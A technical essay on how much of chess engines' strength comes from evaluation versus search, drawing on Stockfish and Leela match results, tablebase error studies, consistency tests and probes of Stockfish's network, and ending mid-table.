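A more informative match on rebel13.nl pits Stockfish 8 against ProDeo, a much weaker engine, with both limited to the same depth. At depth 1 ProDeo scored 44.8%, only about 36 Elo behind. So with hardly any search, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was not much better than ProDeo's, and most of its superiority in normal games must have come from searching better. But at depth 4 ProDeo scored 92%. Stockfish skips so many moves that its shallow searches are poor, and it pulled ahead only from depth 10. This does no harm in normal play, because skipping moves lets it search much deeper in the same time.

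In self-play matches on the same site, Stockfish 9 gained only 23 Elo when its search depth increased from 1 to 2, 254 from 8 to 9, and 29 from 20 to 21. The gains from depth 1 to depth 20 add up to about 2,260 Elo. The true difference is probably smaller, since self-play tends to exaggerate differences in strength, but no change to the evaluation in Stockfish's history has gained nearly as much.

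Leela is easier to test without search, because its policy head produces a move after a single run of the network. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, Mike (2019) played Leela against Stockfish 10 with both engines limited to one position per move, and Leela won 55–0. That score is less impressive than it looks, because one position gives Stockfish hardly any chance to compare its moves. Even a depth 1 search from the starting position visits 20 positions. The number of positions Stockfish 10 needed to draw level, about 4,500 per move, is more informative. This was a year before Stockfish had a network.

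With ten positions per move, Leela did no better than with one. Another participant, Kevin Kirkpatrick, suspected the cause was a default setting that makes the search less likely to try new moves, so that for the first few dozen visits it mostly repeats the policy head's choice. At 100 positions per move, Leela matched Stockfish at about 56,000.

### Grandmaster play from a single network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, the model scores each legal move once and plays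 the one with the highest score, without explicitly calculating the opponent's replies.

The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

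They also held a tournament among the programs, with 400 games for each pair. The resulting ratings can be compared with one another, but not with the ratings from games against humans.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | 2470 |
| Leela, policy head only | 2292 |
| Leela, value head only | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 search steps | 2858 |
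| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 |

"Value head only" means running the network on the position after each legal move, so it amounts to a one-ply search. Compared with that baseline, a 400-step search added 440 Elo for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero. The transformer finished 412 Elo below the version of Stockfish that produced its training scores.

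The searchless model can't detect repetitions, so hand-written code checks for them. In completely winning positions it scored many moves about equally, so it tended to play aimlessly and sometimes failed to win. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish's search confirm the scores and choose among the moves.

Lc0 (2024), the Leela project, tested its own networks without search on hard Lichess puzzles and found that the latest ones solved clearly more than the 270-million-parameter transformer. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the policy head of its BT4 network is 270 Elo stronger than that of its best network from 2021, with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation per position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeats the approach of Ruoss and colleagues using scores from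 Stockfish 17.

Two projects from 2026 varied the search while keeping a small network fixed. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) used a network with 3.45 million parameters. Against a ladder of Stockfish opponents, the network was rated 2448 without search, 2734 with 800 search steps and 2967 with 12,800, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Doubling the parameters made no detectable difference, while training on eight times as much data added about 90 Elo. Alsakka warns that the ratings are uncertain by about 100 points, and reports that an apparent fivefold saving in search time disappeared in direct matches.

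*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares three stages of one training run. The earliest rated 2,331 with 64 searches per move and 2,710 with 400. The latest scored slightly better than the earliest with 64 searches and clearly worse with 400. Each match had only 100 games, so this could be chance, but a network that plays better with a light search may not do so with a heavy one.

### Searching over random numbers

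At the opposite extreme, Beal and Smith (1994) kept the search but replaced the evaluation scores at the ends of the branches with random numbers. At depth 1, the program therefore played random moves, but it played better the deeper it searched.

The reason is that the search counts options without being told to. Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1 and White looks two plies ahead. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, and the lowest of k random numbers averages

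1 / (k + 1).

A move that leaves Black 4 replies is therefore worth 0.20 on average, and one that leaves Black 24 replies is worth 0.04, so White tends to choose the move that restricts Black. At three plies White also picks the highest of several numbers, so positions where White has many moves score better. Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, prove that if one move always leaves the opponent no more choice than another move does, and leaves its own side no less, a search over random numbers is at least as likely to choose it. In chess, having more moves than the opponent usually goes with having more or better-placed pieces. Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, adds that the search counts available moves at every level of the tree, not just the last.

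A deep search also finds checkmates, which would improve play even if the random numbers had no effect. To control for this, Beal and Smith used a comparison program that scored every unfinished position as zero.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes a later test that was closer to a real engine. One version scored positions by material plus a random number worth less than a pawn, and the other by material alone. At five plies, the version with the random number scored 63%, a gain of about 92 Elo. When both versions also had a quiescence search, it scored 97%, a gain of about 600 Elo. Adding the quiescence search made the same change to the evaluation worth more than six times as much Elo.

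None of this makes a random evaluation good. In 2010, Daniel Shawul put one into a working engine and played 300 games against TSCP, a simple engine. *Result 10000* describes the outcome as disastrous. In another thread, *Questions for the Stockfish team*, bob maintains that an evaluation that is 99% random "plays decent chess" given a little more time, but another participant points out that a game cited against this claim had already used that much time.

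At the other end, Levene and Fenner note that a perfect evaluation would make deep search pointless, because looking one ply ahead would be enough. Real engines are somewhere in between, and sometimes even an enormous search can't make up for a wrong evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela saved a lost position by building a fortress. Stockfish still gave the position +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Every line it searched ended in a position where it appeared to have a large advantage, so searching more lines didn't correct the error.

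### Why there is no single percentage

People often say that search does most of the work in Stockfish. The matches don't support any particular number for "most", and an invented example shows why. Suppose an engine can have a simple or a trained evaluation, and a short or a long search, with these ratings:

| | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evaluation | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Trained evaluation | 1,600 | 3,400 |

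The best version is 2,400 Elo stronger than the worst. If the programmers add the long search first, it contributes 1,200 Elo and the trained evaluation contributes the other 1,200, so each gets half the credit. If they add the trained evaluation first, it contributes 600 and the long search contributes 1,800, so search gets 75%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the trained evaluation adds 600 Elo more under a long search than under a short one, and that extra 600 counts toward whichever part is added last.

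A common solution is to average over the two orders, which is known in game theory as the Shapley value:

search: (1,200 + 1,800) / 2 = 1,500, or 62.5%

evaluation: (600 + 1,200) / 2 = 900, or 37.5%.

This treats the parts equally, but the answer still depends on the starting point. If random numbers replaced the simple evaluation, that version might rate 600 with the short search and 900 with the long one. The best version would still be the same engine at 3,400. Search would then get an average of 1,050 Elo and evaluation 1,750, reversing the shares to 37.5% and 62.5%. The share of Stockfish's strength that comes from its network therefore has meaning only relative to a stated alternative, such as the classical evaluation at 10+0.1.

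Real results have another complication, which is the choice of scale. The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 can be chained together to estimate what six times the thinking time was worth to each version, starting from 10+0.1. From the three-move openings, it was worth about 113 Elo to Stockfish 14 and 76 to Stockfish 17, so extra time seems to help the better engine less. But many of these games are draws, which squeezes Elo differences between strong engines. The developers therefore also use a measure based on pairs of games, in which the engines play the same opening twice with colours swapped:

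−100 × log₁₀((2 × L2 + L1) / (2 × W2 + W1)).

W2 and L2 are the numbers of pairs won and lost by 2–0, and W1 and L1 are the numbers won and lost by 1½–½. Tied pairs don't count. On this scale, the extra time in the same games is worth about 167 points to Stockfish 14 and 216 to Stockfish 17, so it helps the stronger engine more. At least in these games, whether a longer search helps a stronger program more or less than a weaker one depends on how one counts draws.

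*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* also doesn't separate evaluation from search. It compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over that period, similarly priced processors became about eight times faster, and eight times the computation gained Stockfish 3 about 189 Elo. The gap between the versions was 379 Elo on a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so faster hardware accounts for 50% of the progress by the first measure and 30% by the second. The rest came from changes to the program, including both evaluation and search. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13.

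Alsakka sums up the relationship as "strength = evaluator × search". The formula is too neat, since nobody has a unit for either factor, but it shows why we can't say what percentage of the engine's strength comes from search. It makes no more sense than asking how much of the area of a field 50 metres long and 20 metres wide is due to its length.

### Is a trained evaluation just stored search?

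A more basic objection to dividing the credit between evaluation and search is that Stockfish's networks learn from scores that depend on earlier searches. On this view, the 93 Elo gained by introducing the network should also be credited to search, specifically to search done during training.

The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues plays at grandmaster level without searching. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor thread to produce the model's training scores. The model solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training, so memorisation doesn't explain its strength. It learned a compressed approximation of Stockfish's search results that carries over to new positions.

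Stored search is not a full substitute for live search, however, because adding live search to a well-trained network still makes it much stronger. Leela's value head had learned from games played with search, and 400 more steps of search during play still added 440 Elo. Alsakka's network had learned from Stockfish's scores, and it gained 286 Elo from 800 steps. A network of fixed size keeps general patterns but loses the details of particular positions, and those details often decide tactical games.

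The fortress shows the reverse. Stockfish's live search of 11 billion positions failed to reveal what *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* says its largest network can detect in such positions. That network's knowledge can't be a stored copy of Stockfish's search, since that search got the answer wrong. It more likely comes from many other games in which similar positions ended in draws. Someone who holds the stored-search view could reply that a finished game is also a line of play, followed to its end. But then any evaluation learned from experience counts as search, including a human grandmaster's, and the view is no longer specific to engines.

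Using search to train a better evaluation doesn't always work. Alsakka tried to improve the small network through self-play on two computers, with no outside scores to learn from, but the network never got past its plateau. Leela's project has succeeded, but with a much larger network and years of games from volunteers' computers.

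## Checking the evaluation against exact answers

A match shows which of two engines plays better, but it won't reveal an error if both engines give a position the same wrong score. To find such errors, researchers use positions whose true result is known. They also use pairs of positions that must have the same result, because if an engine scores the two differently, at least one score is wrong.

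### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase is a database that records, for every position with a given small set of pieces, whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. The free Syzygy tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, kings included, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on three- and four-piece endgames, using only positions where a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was still correct. The paper compared a strong network from 2021 with a weak one from early in its training. Each played first without search, choosing the move with the highest policy probability, and then with 400 search steps. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece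 endgames.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 steps | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
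| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Across all six endgames, the weak network made mistakes in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with 400 steps of search. The strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search and in about one in 29,000 with it. In these endgames, training therefore reduced mistakes more than search did, and the two together reduced them far more than either alone.

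Without search, the strong network is less accurate in some kinds of position than its average error rates suggest. With queen against rook, it spoiled 0.15% of the wins but 2% of the draws, which are rare in that endgame. It also made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions have, perhaps because such positions seldom came up in training. Search first removes the mistakes that are punished quickly. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that even a small search eliminated all errors where the relevant checkmate was less than 35 plies away.

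Haque and colleagues also traced individual mistakes to parts of the engine. In one position, a queen move to g1 wins and a queen move to a1 only draws. The policy head gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% to 9.7%, but the value head rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the other at 0.01, so the search corrected the choice almost at once. In another position the value head was wrong too. It gave 0.91 to a king move that draws and 0.85 to one that wins, and Leela needed about 12,000 search steps to switch to the winning move. A short search can also make the choice worse. In a third position the policy head gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability than a drawing king move, but the value head rated the king move higher, and Leela played it in searches of up to 1,600 steps. From 2,700 steps on, it played the pawn move.

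*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports a similar test of Stockfish 15.1 and a newer version of Leela, with five-piece endgames added. These are some of the error rates without search.

| Endgame and correct result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Queen v rook, draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook v rook, win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook v pawn, win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen v pawn, win | 0.46% | 0.82% |
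| Queen and rook v pawn, win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight v pawn, draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| All wins tested | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All draws tested | 1.67% | 1.07% |

I would be careful with the comparison between the columns.

Sadmine and colleagues refer to Stockfish's "policy", but Stockfish has no policy head, so its moves probably came from a one-ply search. They also set both engines to a rating of 2850. In Stockfish, this setting weakens play by design, so it may have caused some of the mistakes. Leela's error rates also vary with the set-up. When each side had one pawn, Leela made mistakes in about 0.4% of positions in the earlier study and in 1.4% to 1.8% in this one.

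Both engines improved greatly when they searched up to 400 positions, and Leela stayed ahead in the endgames that Sadmine and colleagues retested. But 400 positions is a very small search for Stockfish. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that Stockfish 15.1 needs about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Leela does with 400.

Oddly, with queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish spoiled about 0.39% of the wins when the pawn was under attack, but only 0.08% when it was safe. Stalemate may be the reason. Capturing the last pawn can leave Black's king without a legal move, which is an immediate draw, but the network would still score the position as an easy win, and a search that stops there or looks only at captures would miss the draw. If so, the mistakes come mainly from the shallow search. Stockfish 18 detects stalemates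 much better, according to its announcement, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the tablebase test on version 18 or 19.

In real games, such errors have little effect on Stockfish's results. The engine can look up tablebase results during its search, and the developers have measured how much this helps in games at 10+0.1. Six-piece tablebases added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, 7 to 11 Elo to the next three releases, which had the network, and less than 3 Elo to Stockfish 15.

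### A known checkmate

A position with too many pieces for a tablebase can still have a known answer if someone has worked out a forced checkmate. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Stockfish 14 a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, in which White mates in 15 moves. The engine found the mate only at a nominal depth of 37, after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. The solution gives up a knight when White is already behind in material, so the search probably tried the key move late and to a reduced depth, which makes this mostly a failure of the search.

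Leela didn't find the mate after searching 60 million positions. Its policy head gave the correct first move a probability of 7.4%. It gave another knight move 15.8%, and the search spent 92.5% of its positions on that move. Once Maharaj and colleagues played the correct first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Both the network and the search therefore contributed to Leela's failure. These results are for 2021 versions, and later releases may well do better.

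### Equivalent positions

Swapping the colours of all the pieces, flipping the board top to bottom and giving the move to the other player produces an equivalent position. A good engine should give both positions the same score from the point of view of the side to move. Fluri and colleagues tested this and three similar rules. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the score. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change it either, and playing the engine's recommended move should hardly change it.

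Scores range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than 0.25.

| Test | Leela, 400 positions | Stockfish with network, 81,000 | Stockfish classical, 81,000 | Stockfish classical, 4.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | 0.01% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 0.6% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
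| Only legal move played | 0.05% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Recommended move played | 0.2% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The Stockfish columns can be compared with one another but not directly with Leela's, because Stockfish treats any sufficiently large advantage as a certain win, which exaggerates the differences. With colours swapped, the network and the classical evaluation do about equally badly in a search of 81,000 positions, and a longer search helps a lot.

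The network can't score two colour-swapped positions differently, because the program describes the board from each player's own side and so produces exactly the same inputs for both. The 4.7% must therefore come from the rest of the engine. Rotating the board by 90 degrees does change the inputs, and nobody built this symmetry into the network. It is still far more consistent under rotation than the classical evaluation for the same number of positions, so it evidently learned in training that direction matters little when there are no pawns.

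In Leela, more of the inconsistency comes from the network. When Leela ran its network only once, its score changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of recommended moves. This fell to 0.2% when it searched 400 positions, and to 0.03% with 3,200. The rare failures can still be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest disagreements. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

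Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. In 2023 Méndez and colleagues used it on Stockfish 15 at a depth of 10 and reported many faults. In 2025 Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the tests. Both teams counted two scores x and y as inconsistent only if the difference was large in centipawns and also large relative to the scores:

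|x − y| / (|x| + |y|).

This is about 0.05 for scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns, where the game is won either way, and 0.5 for scores of 50 and 150, although both pairs are 100 centipawns apart.

At depth 10, Martin and colleagues got nearly the same results as the original study. With colours swapped, about 10% of the pairs differed by more than 100 centipawns and by more than 0.5 on the relative measure. Searching to depth 15 or 20 didn't make these differences rarer on the original positions, many of which were random or came from checkmate problems. But searching to depth 20 made them much rarer on positions from real games. Among 21,000 positions from Lichess, left-right reflections almost never produced a serious difference.

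An evaluation from a single search depth can still be misleading. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 scored a position from a Magnus Carlsen game at +0.66 for White, but scored the same position with colours swapped at −2.17 instead of −0.66. From depth 25 to depth 30, the scores agreed within the usual tolerance. Martin and colleagues also searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and the disagreements stopped beyond some depth in every position.

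Martin and colleagues traced most of the disagreements at shallow depth to the order in which the program lists legal moves. The order depends on the squares' numbers, so reflecting the board changes it, and the search then prunes different moves. When they made the program list moves in the same order for both versions of a position, the difference disappeared completely in 95% of the random positions that had shown one and in about two-thirds of the Lichess positions. At depth 20, it disappeared completely in only 10% of the random positions and 5% of the Lichess positions, though in about half the cases the remaining difference was below 0.4 pawns. They can't explain all the remaining differences, but the cause is most likely elsewhere in the search, since the network's inputs are the same for both versions. They call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because enforcing a consistent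 order would slow the engine down without making it play better. They found slightly fewer disagreements in Stockfish 16, the newest version they tested.

### Penrose's fortress

In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published an extreme example of a fortress, with White to move.

| Side | Pieces |
|---|---|
| White | King e2; pawns a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | King a6; queen a5; rooks a4, b5; bishops e5, f4, g3; pawns a3, b4, c5, b6, a7 |

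Black is 29 pawns ahead by the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5 and a bishop 3. But Black's queen and both rooks are boxed in, mostly by Black's own pieces. All five black pawns are blocked, and the king can't go to b7 because White's pawn on c6 guards it. Only the bishops can move. All three are on dark squares and all of White's pawns are on light squares, so the bishops can never capture one. White can keep moving the king on light squares, where no bishop can give check. White must not capture either rook, since this would let Black's other pieces out. Eventually White can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule.

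Chess.com's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* reports that Stockfish 8 still evaluated the position at about −28 after five minutes, a score close to a plain count of the material. According to Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), Penrose said that a chess computer "just assumes a black win", while a human can quickly tell otherwise. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* says the institute hoped to learn about human insight by scanning the brains of people who solved the puzzle. Friedel (2017), in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, found neither the position nor the logic of the experiment compelling.

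The score does show that Stockfish 8's evaluation made almost no allowance for pieces that can never move. Its search could establish that nothing would ever change only by following the lines to a draw, whereas the argument about light and dark squares covers every line at once. The engine also applied general rules where they don't matter. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that moving White's king to the centre made Stockfish's score even worse for White, though the position is still a draw.

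Computers can recognise some fortresses. In the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Peter Kasinski found that the engine Komodo recognised the draw immediately once he removed two of the three bishops. The fortress works the same way with one bishop, but the search is much smaller. There are 26 free dark squares, so one bishop has at most 26 places to stand, while three have up to 2,600 arrangements (26 × 25 × 24 / 6). This suggests that the number of positions was a large part of the difficulty. Leela has also built a fortress in a game where Stockfish's score stayed wrong for over 100 moves.

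Stockfish 8 had no neural network, so its score of −28 is not evidence about what the current network has learned. The error came from the classical evaluation and the search together. A more informative test would have a current version play White and check whether it avoids capturing the rooks, since a wrong score matters only if it leads to a wrong move.

### Correcting the evaluation during the search

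Stockfish 18 uses correction history to correct for errors that the network repeats across similar positions. The engine keeps tables that group positions by features such as pawn structure. After searching a position, it compares the search score with the original evaluation and stores part of the difference. When it later evaluates another position in the same group, it adds the stored correction.

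Suppose the network gives a position +150 and the search gives it +30, so the evaluation was 120 too high. If the engine stores an eighth of the error, it lowers the next evaluation in that group by 15. Further searches that find the same error increase the correction, but the network's weights don't change. These numbers are invented, and the real formula also accounts for search depth.

This method suits fortresses, because the pawns don't move and many positions share an entry. But it works only when the search returns a different score from the network's. If every line in Penrose's position ended at about −28, the two scores would match and there would be nothing to correct. Once some lines reach a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule, the corrections can move the scores of related positions closer to zero, including positions whose own lines don't reach a draw.

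The developers say that this and other changes to the search let Stockfish 18 evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but they give no figures. The same release also added the new threat inputs to the network, so even a correct score for Penrose's position from Stockfish 18 or 19 wouldn't show whether the network or the search had improved. To find out, someone would have to compare the network's own output with the score after the search.

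## Reading human chess concepts from the network

Until August 2023, Stockfish's code contained the classical evaluation alongside the network. The classical evaluation adds up numbers for chess concepts such as mobility and king safety, each calculated from the position by its own code. Researchers can test whether a combination of these numbers predicts the network's scores, and whether a probe can read them from the network's internal activity.

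Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did both with Stockfish 14.1, released in October 2021. They took 100,000 random positions from training data that Leela had generated. For each position they computed the 13 concepts of the classical evaluation, the classical evaluation itself and the network's evaluation, all without search. The network in this version had no threat inputs, so it received only the placement of the pieces.

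### Fitting the network's scores

They began with the values of the pieces, by fitting a weighted sum to the scores:

score ≈ w_P ΔP + w_N ΔN + w_B ΔB + w_R ΔR + w_Q ΔQ.

ΔQ is the difference between the two sides' numbers of queens, and the other terms are the same differences for pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. Dividing w_Q by w_P gives the value of a queen in pawns. Both evaluations gave values close to the textbook ones of 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The classical evaluation's values were slightly higher, especially for the queen, and the network's were slightly lower. In both, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied, probably because one extra pawn often decides an endgame.

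In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a thesis that reprints the study, Pálsson (2024) infers from the lower values that the network gives more weight to other things, such as where the pieces stand. The ratios can't show that, because a network that gave half as much weight to all material, pawns included, would produce the same ratios.

A fitted value is also only an average over many positions. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) measured what a piece is worth in one particular position by removing it and recording how much the evaluation changed. They did this for about 12 million pieces from grandmaster games, using Stockfish 17 at a depth of 20. A model given only a piece's type, colour and square was off by 0.78 pawns on average. Adding information about the rest of the board reduced the error to 0.65. The better model predicted a value of about 4.5 pawns for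 a black bishop on g7 that was blocked by White's pawns, and about 9.5 for another on g7 that was active on an open diagonal. These measurements include a search, so they don't isolate what Stockfish's network has learned, but they give an idea of how much a single number per piece leaves out.

Pálsson and Björnsson next fitted a weighted sum of all 13 classical concepts. They measured the fit by the explained variance, R²:

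R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here y is the evaluation of a position, ŷ is the fit's prediction of y, and ȳ is the average evaluation. An R² of 1 means the fit is exact, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. R² was 0.999 for the classical evaluation, which mainly confirms that the method works, since that evaluation is itself a sum of the concepts. For the network, R² was 0.497.

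The 2023 paper interprets this figure as a sign of considerable disagreement between the two evaluations. The thesis cites the same figure as evidence that the network contains substantial knowledge that people can explain. Both descriptions are fair. The unexplained half could come from concepts missing from the classical evaluation, familiar concepts that the network calculates differently, or combinations of concepts. For example, if a passed pawn counts for more once the queens are gone, a fixed weight for passed pawns can't express that.

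To divide the explained variance among the concepts, they used the Shapley value, which also served above to divide credit between search and evaluation. Here it is the average increase in R² when a concept joins the fit, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [R²(S and i) − R²(S)].

S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out concept i, |S| is the number of concepts in the set, and n is 13. The 13 concepts can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so they estimated the average from a sample.

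| Concept | What the classical evaluation measures | Network | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Pieces, valued by type and square | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | Whether the ending is hard to win | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | Chances of promoting a pawn | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | Combinations such as a pair of bishops | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | Safe squares the pieces can move to | 0.023 | 0.035 |
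| King safety | Pawn shelter, weak squares and attackers near the king | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | Secure squares in the centre | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Five others | Bonuses and penalties for each type of piece | 0.007 | 0.018 |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the classical evaluation does and more on dynamic concepts such as passed pawns. But their Shapley values for the network don't add up to the R² of the full fit, as Shapley values must. They add up to 0.749 instead of 0.497, while those for the classical evaluation add up to the correct 1.000. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two network figures may come from fits with different settings or positions.

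Even if the network's column is right, the concepts explain less of its scores overall, so most of its entries would be lower anyway. Comparing each entry with the total of its own column is fairer. By that measure, material accounts for 57% of what the concepts explain in the classical evaluation and 55% in the network. Winnable rises from 15% in the classical evaluation to 25% in the network, and passed pawns rise from 4.5% to 7%. King safety still falls, from 8.6% to 2.5%.

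Winnable's weight in the fit is smaller for the network than for the classical evaluation, although its Shapley value is larger. This can happen when concepts overlap. If two concepts nearly always rise and fall together, the fit can put almost all the weight on one, while the Shapley value splits the credit between them. Winnable is a correction that scales down an existing advantage, so it probably overlaps a good deal with the other concepts.

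In a further fit with simpler features, the network gave higher scores for a bishop pair, control of an open file, connected rooks and doubled enemy pawns, other things being equal. Most chess books recommend all of these.

### Probes on the input and the first layer

None of this required looking inside the network. For that, Pálsson and Björnsson used ridge probes, which are weighted sums fitted to keep

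Σ(c − ĉ)² + α Σ w²

as small as possible. Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the probe's prediction, and w stands for the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe doesn't adapt to accidents of the sample. They tried ten values of α between 0.01 and 1,000 and tested the probes on positions left out of the fit. For each of eight concepts, they trained one probe on the network's input and another on the activity after its first layer.

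All eight concepts were easier to read after the first layer. The R² for winnable more than quadrupled, while the R² for space hardly changed. Material was the most readable concept, and threats and king safety were the least. The paper concludes that the network learns to represent these concepts, and notes that winnable is the second most important concept for the network's scores, while space is the least important of the eight.

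This inference runs into some simple algebra. If x is the list of input features, the first layer's sums are a = b + Wx, and a linear probe on those sums calculates

u·a + k = (Wᵀu)·x + (u·b + k).

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the input, with weights Wᵀu, so a linear probe on the input can read anything that a linear probe on the sums can. The improvement must therefore come either from the clipping that follows the sums or from the difficulty of fitting a probe to the input.

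Clipping can make a concept easier to read. For example, winnable depends partly on whether the bishops stand on squares of opposite colours, which makes many endings hard to win. If each side has one bishop, the probe should output 1 when their squares differ in colour and 0 when they match. Let p and q be its weights for White's bishop on a light and a dark square, and r and s the same for Black's. Opposite colours require p + s = 1 and q + r = 1, so the four weights must add up to 2. Matching colours require p + r = 0 and q + s = 0, so they must also add up to 0. No weights satisfy both conditions, and adding a constant doesn't help. With clipping, two sums are enough. One is above zero only when White's bishop is on a light square and Black's is on a dark one, and the other only in the reverse case, so a probe can add the two.

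The other explanation is that the probe has too few positions to learn from. It has to learn weights for 45,056 input features, 22,528 in each list, from no more than 100,000 positions. This makes even counting queens difficult. A player's own queen accounts for 64 × 32 = 2,048 features in each list, one for every combination of the queen's square and the king's, and the probe should give them all the same weight. Many of these combinations occur in few or none of the positions, and the penalty keeps their weights close to zero.

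A probe placed after the first layer has far fewer weights to fit, because each list produces only 1,024 sums in this version. The network was also trained on many more positions than the probe, and that training may have given similar columns to similar features, such as a queen on a6 and a queen on a7. The probe's better result would then still reflect something the network had learned, but the first layer would not have computed the concept.

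To choose between these explanations, we need to know whether the probe came before or after the clipping. The paper places it both "after the first hidden layer", which would usually include the clipping, and after the first linear layer, which wouldn't. Pálsson's thesis uses both expressions too, and it's unclear from either text which applies. The fourfold gain for winnable comes entirely from fitting if the probe came before the clipping, but both effects could have contributed if it came after.

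A useful control would be to replace the first layer's weights with random numbers and retrain the probes, which would show how much of the gain depends on the network's training. In their later study, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson discuss doubts about the reliability of concept probing. They also moved the probe one layer deeper, because a probe directly after a linear layer only has to decode that layer's weights.

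The 2023 study also trained separate probes for each of the eight ranges of piece counts. The "winnable" and "passed pawns" concepts became easier to read as the number of pieces fell, which the authors interpret as the concepts becoming more relevant to the network. But the probes read the network at a point before its eight sets of small layers. Up to that point, the network does the same arithmetic with the same weights in every position, so the differences must come from the positions. For instance, most openings have no passed pawns, so the concept hardly varies there. A readable concept also may have no effect on play.

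### Forks, promotions and attacks

Pálsson and Björnsson also picked out positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, and inspected some of them by hand. They show four of these positions. The piece count in the table uses the textbook values.

| White | Black | Ahead on piece count | Classical prefers | Network prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
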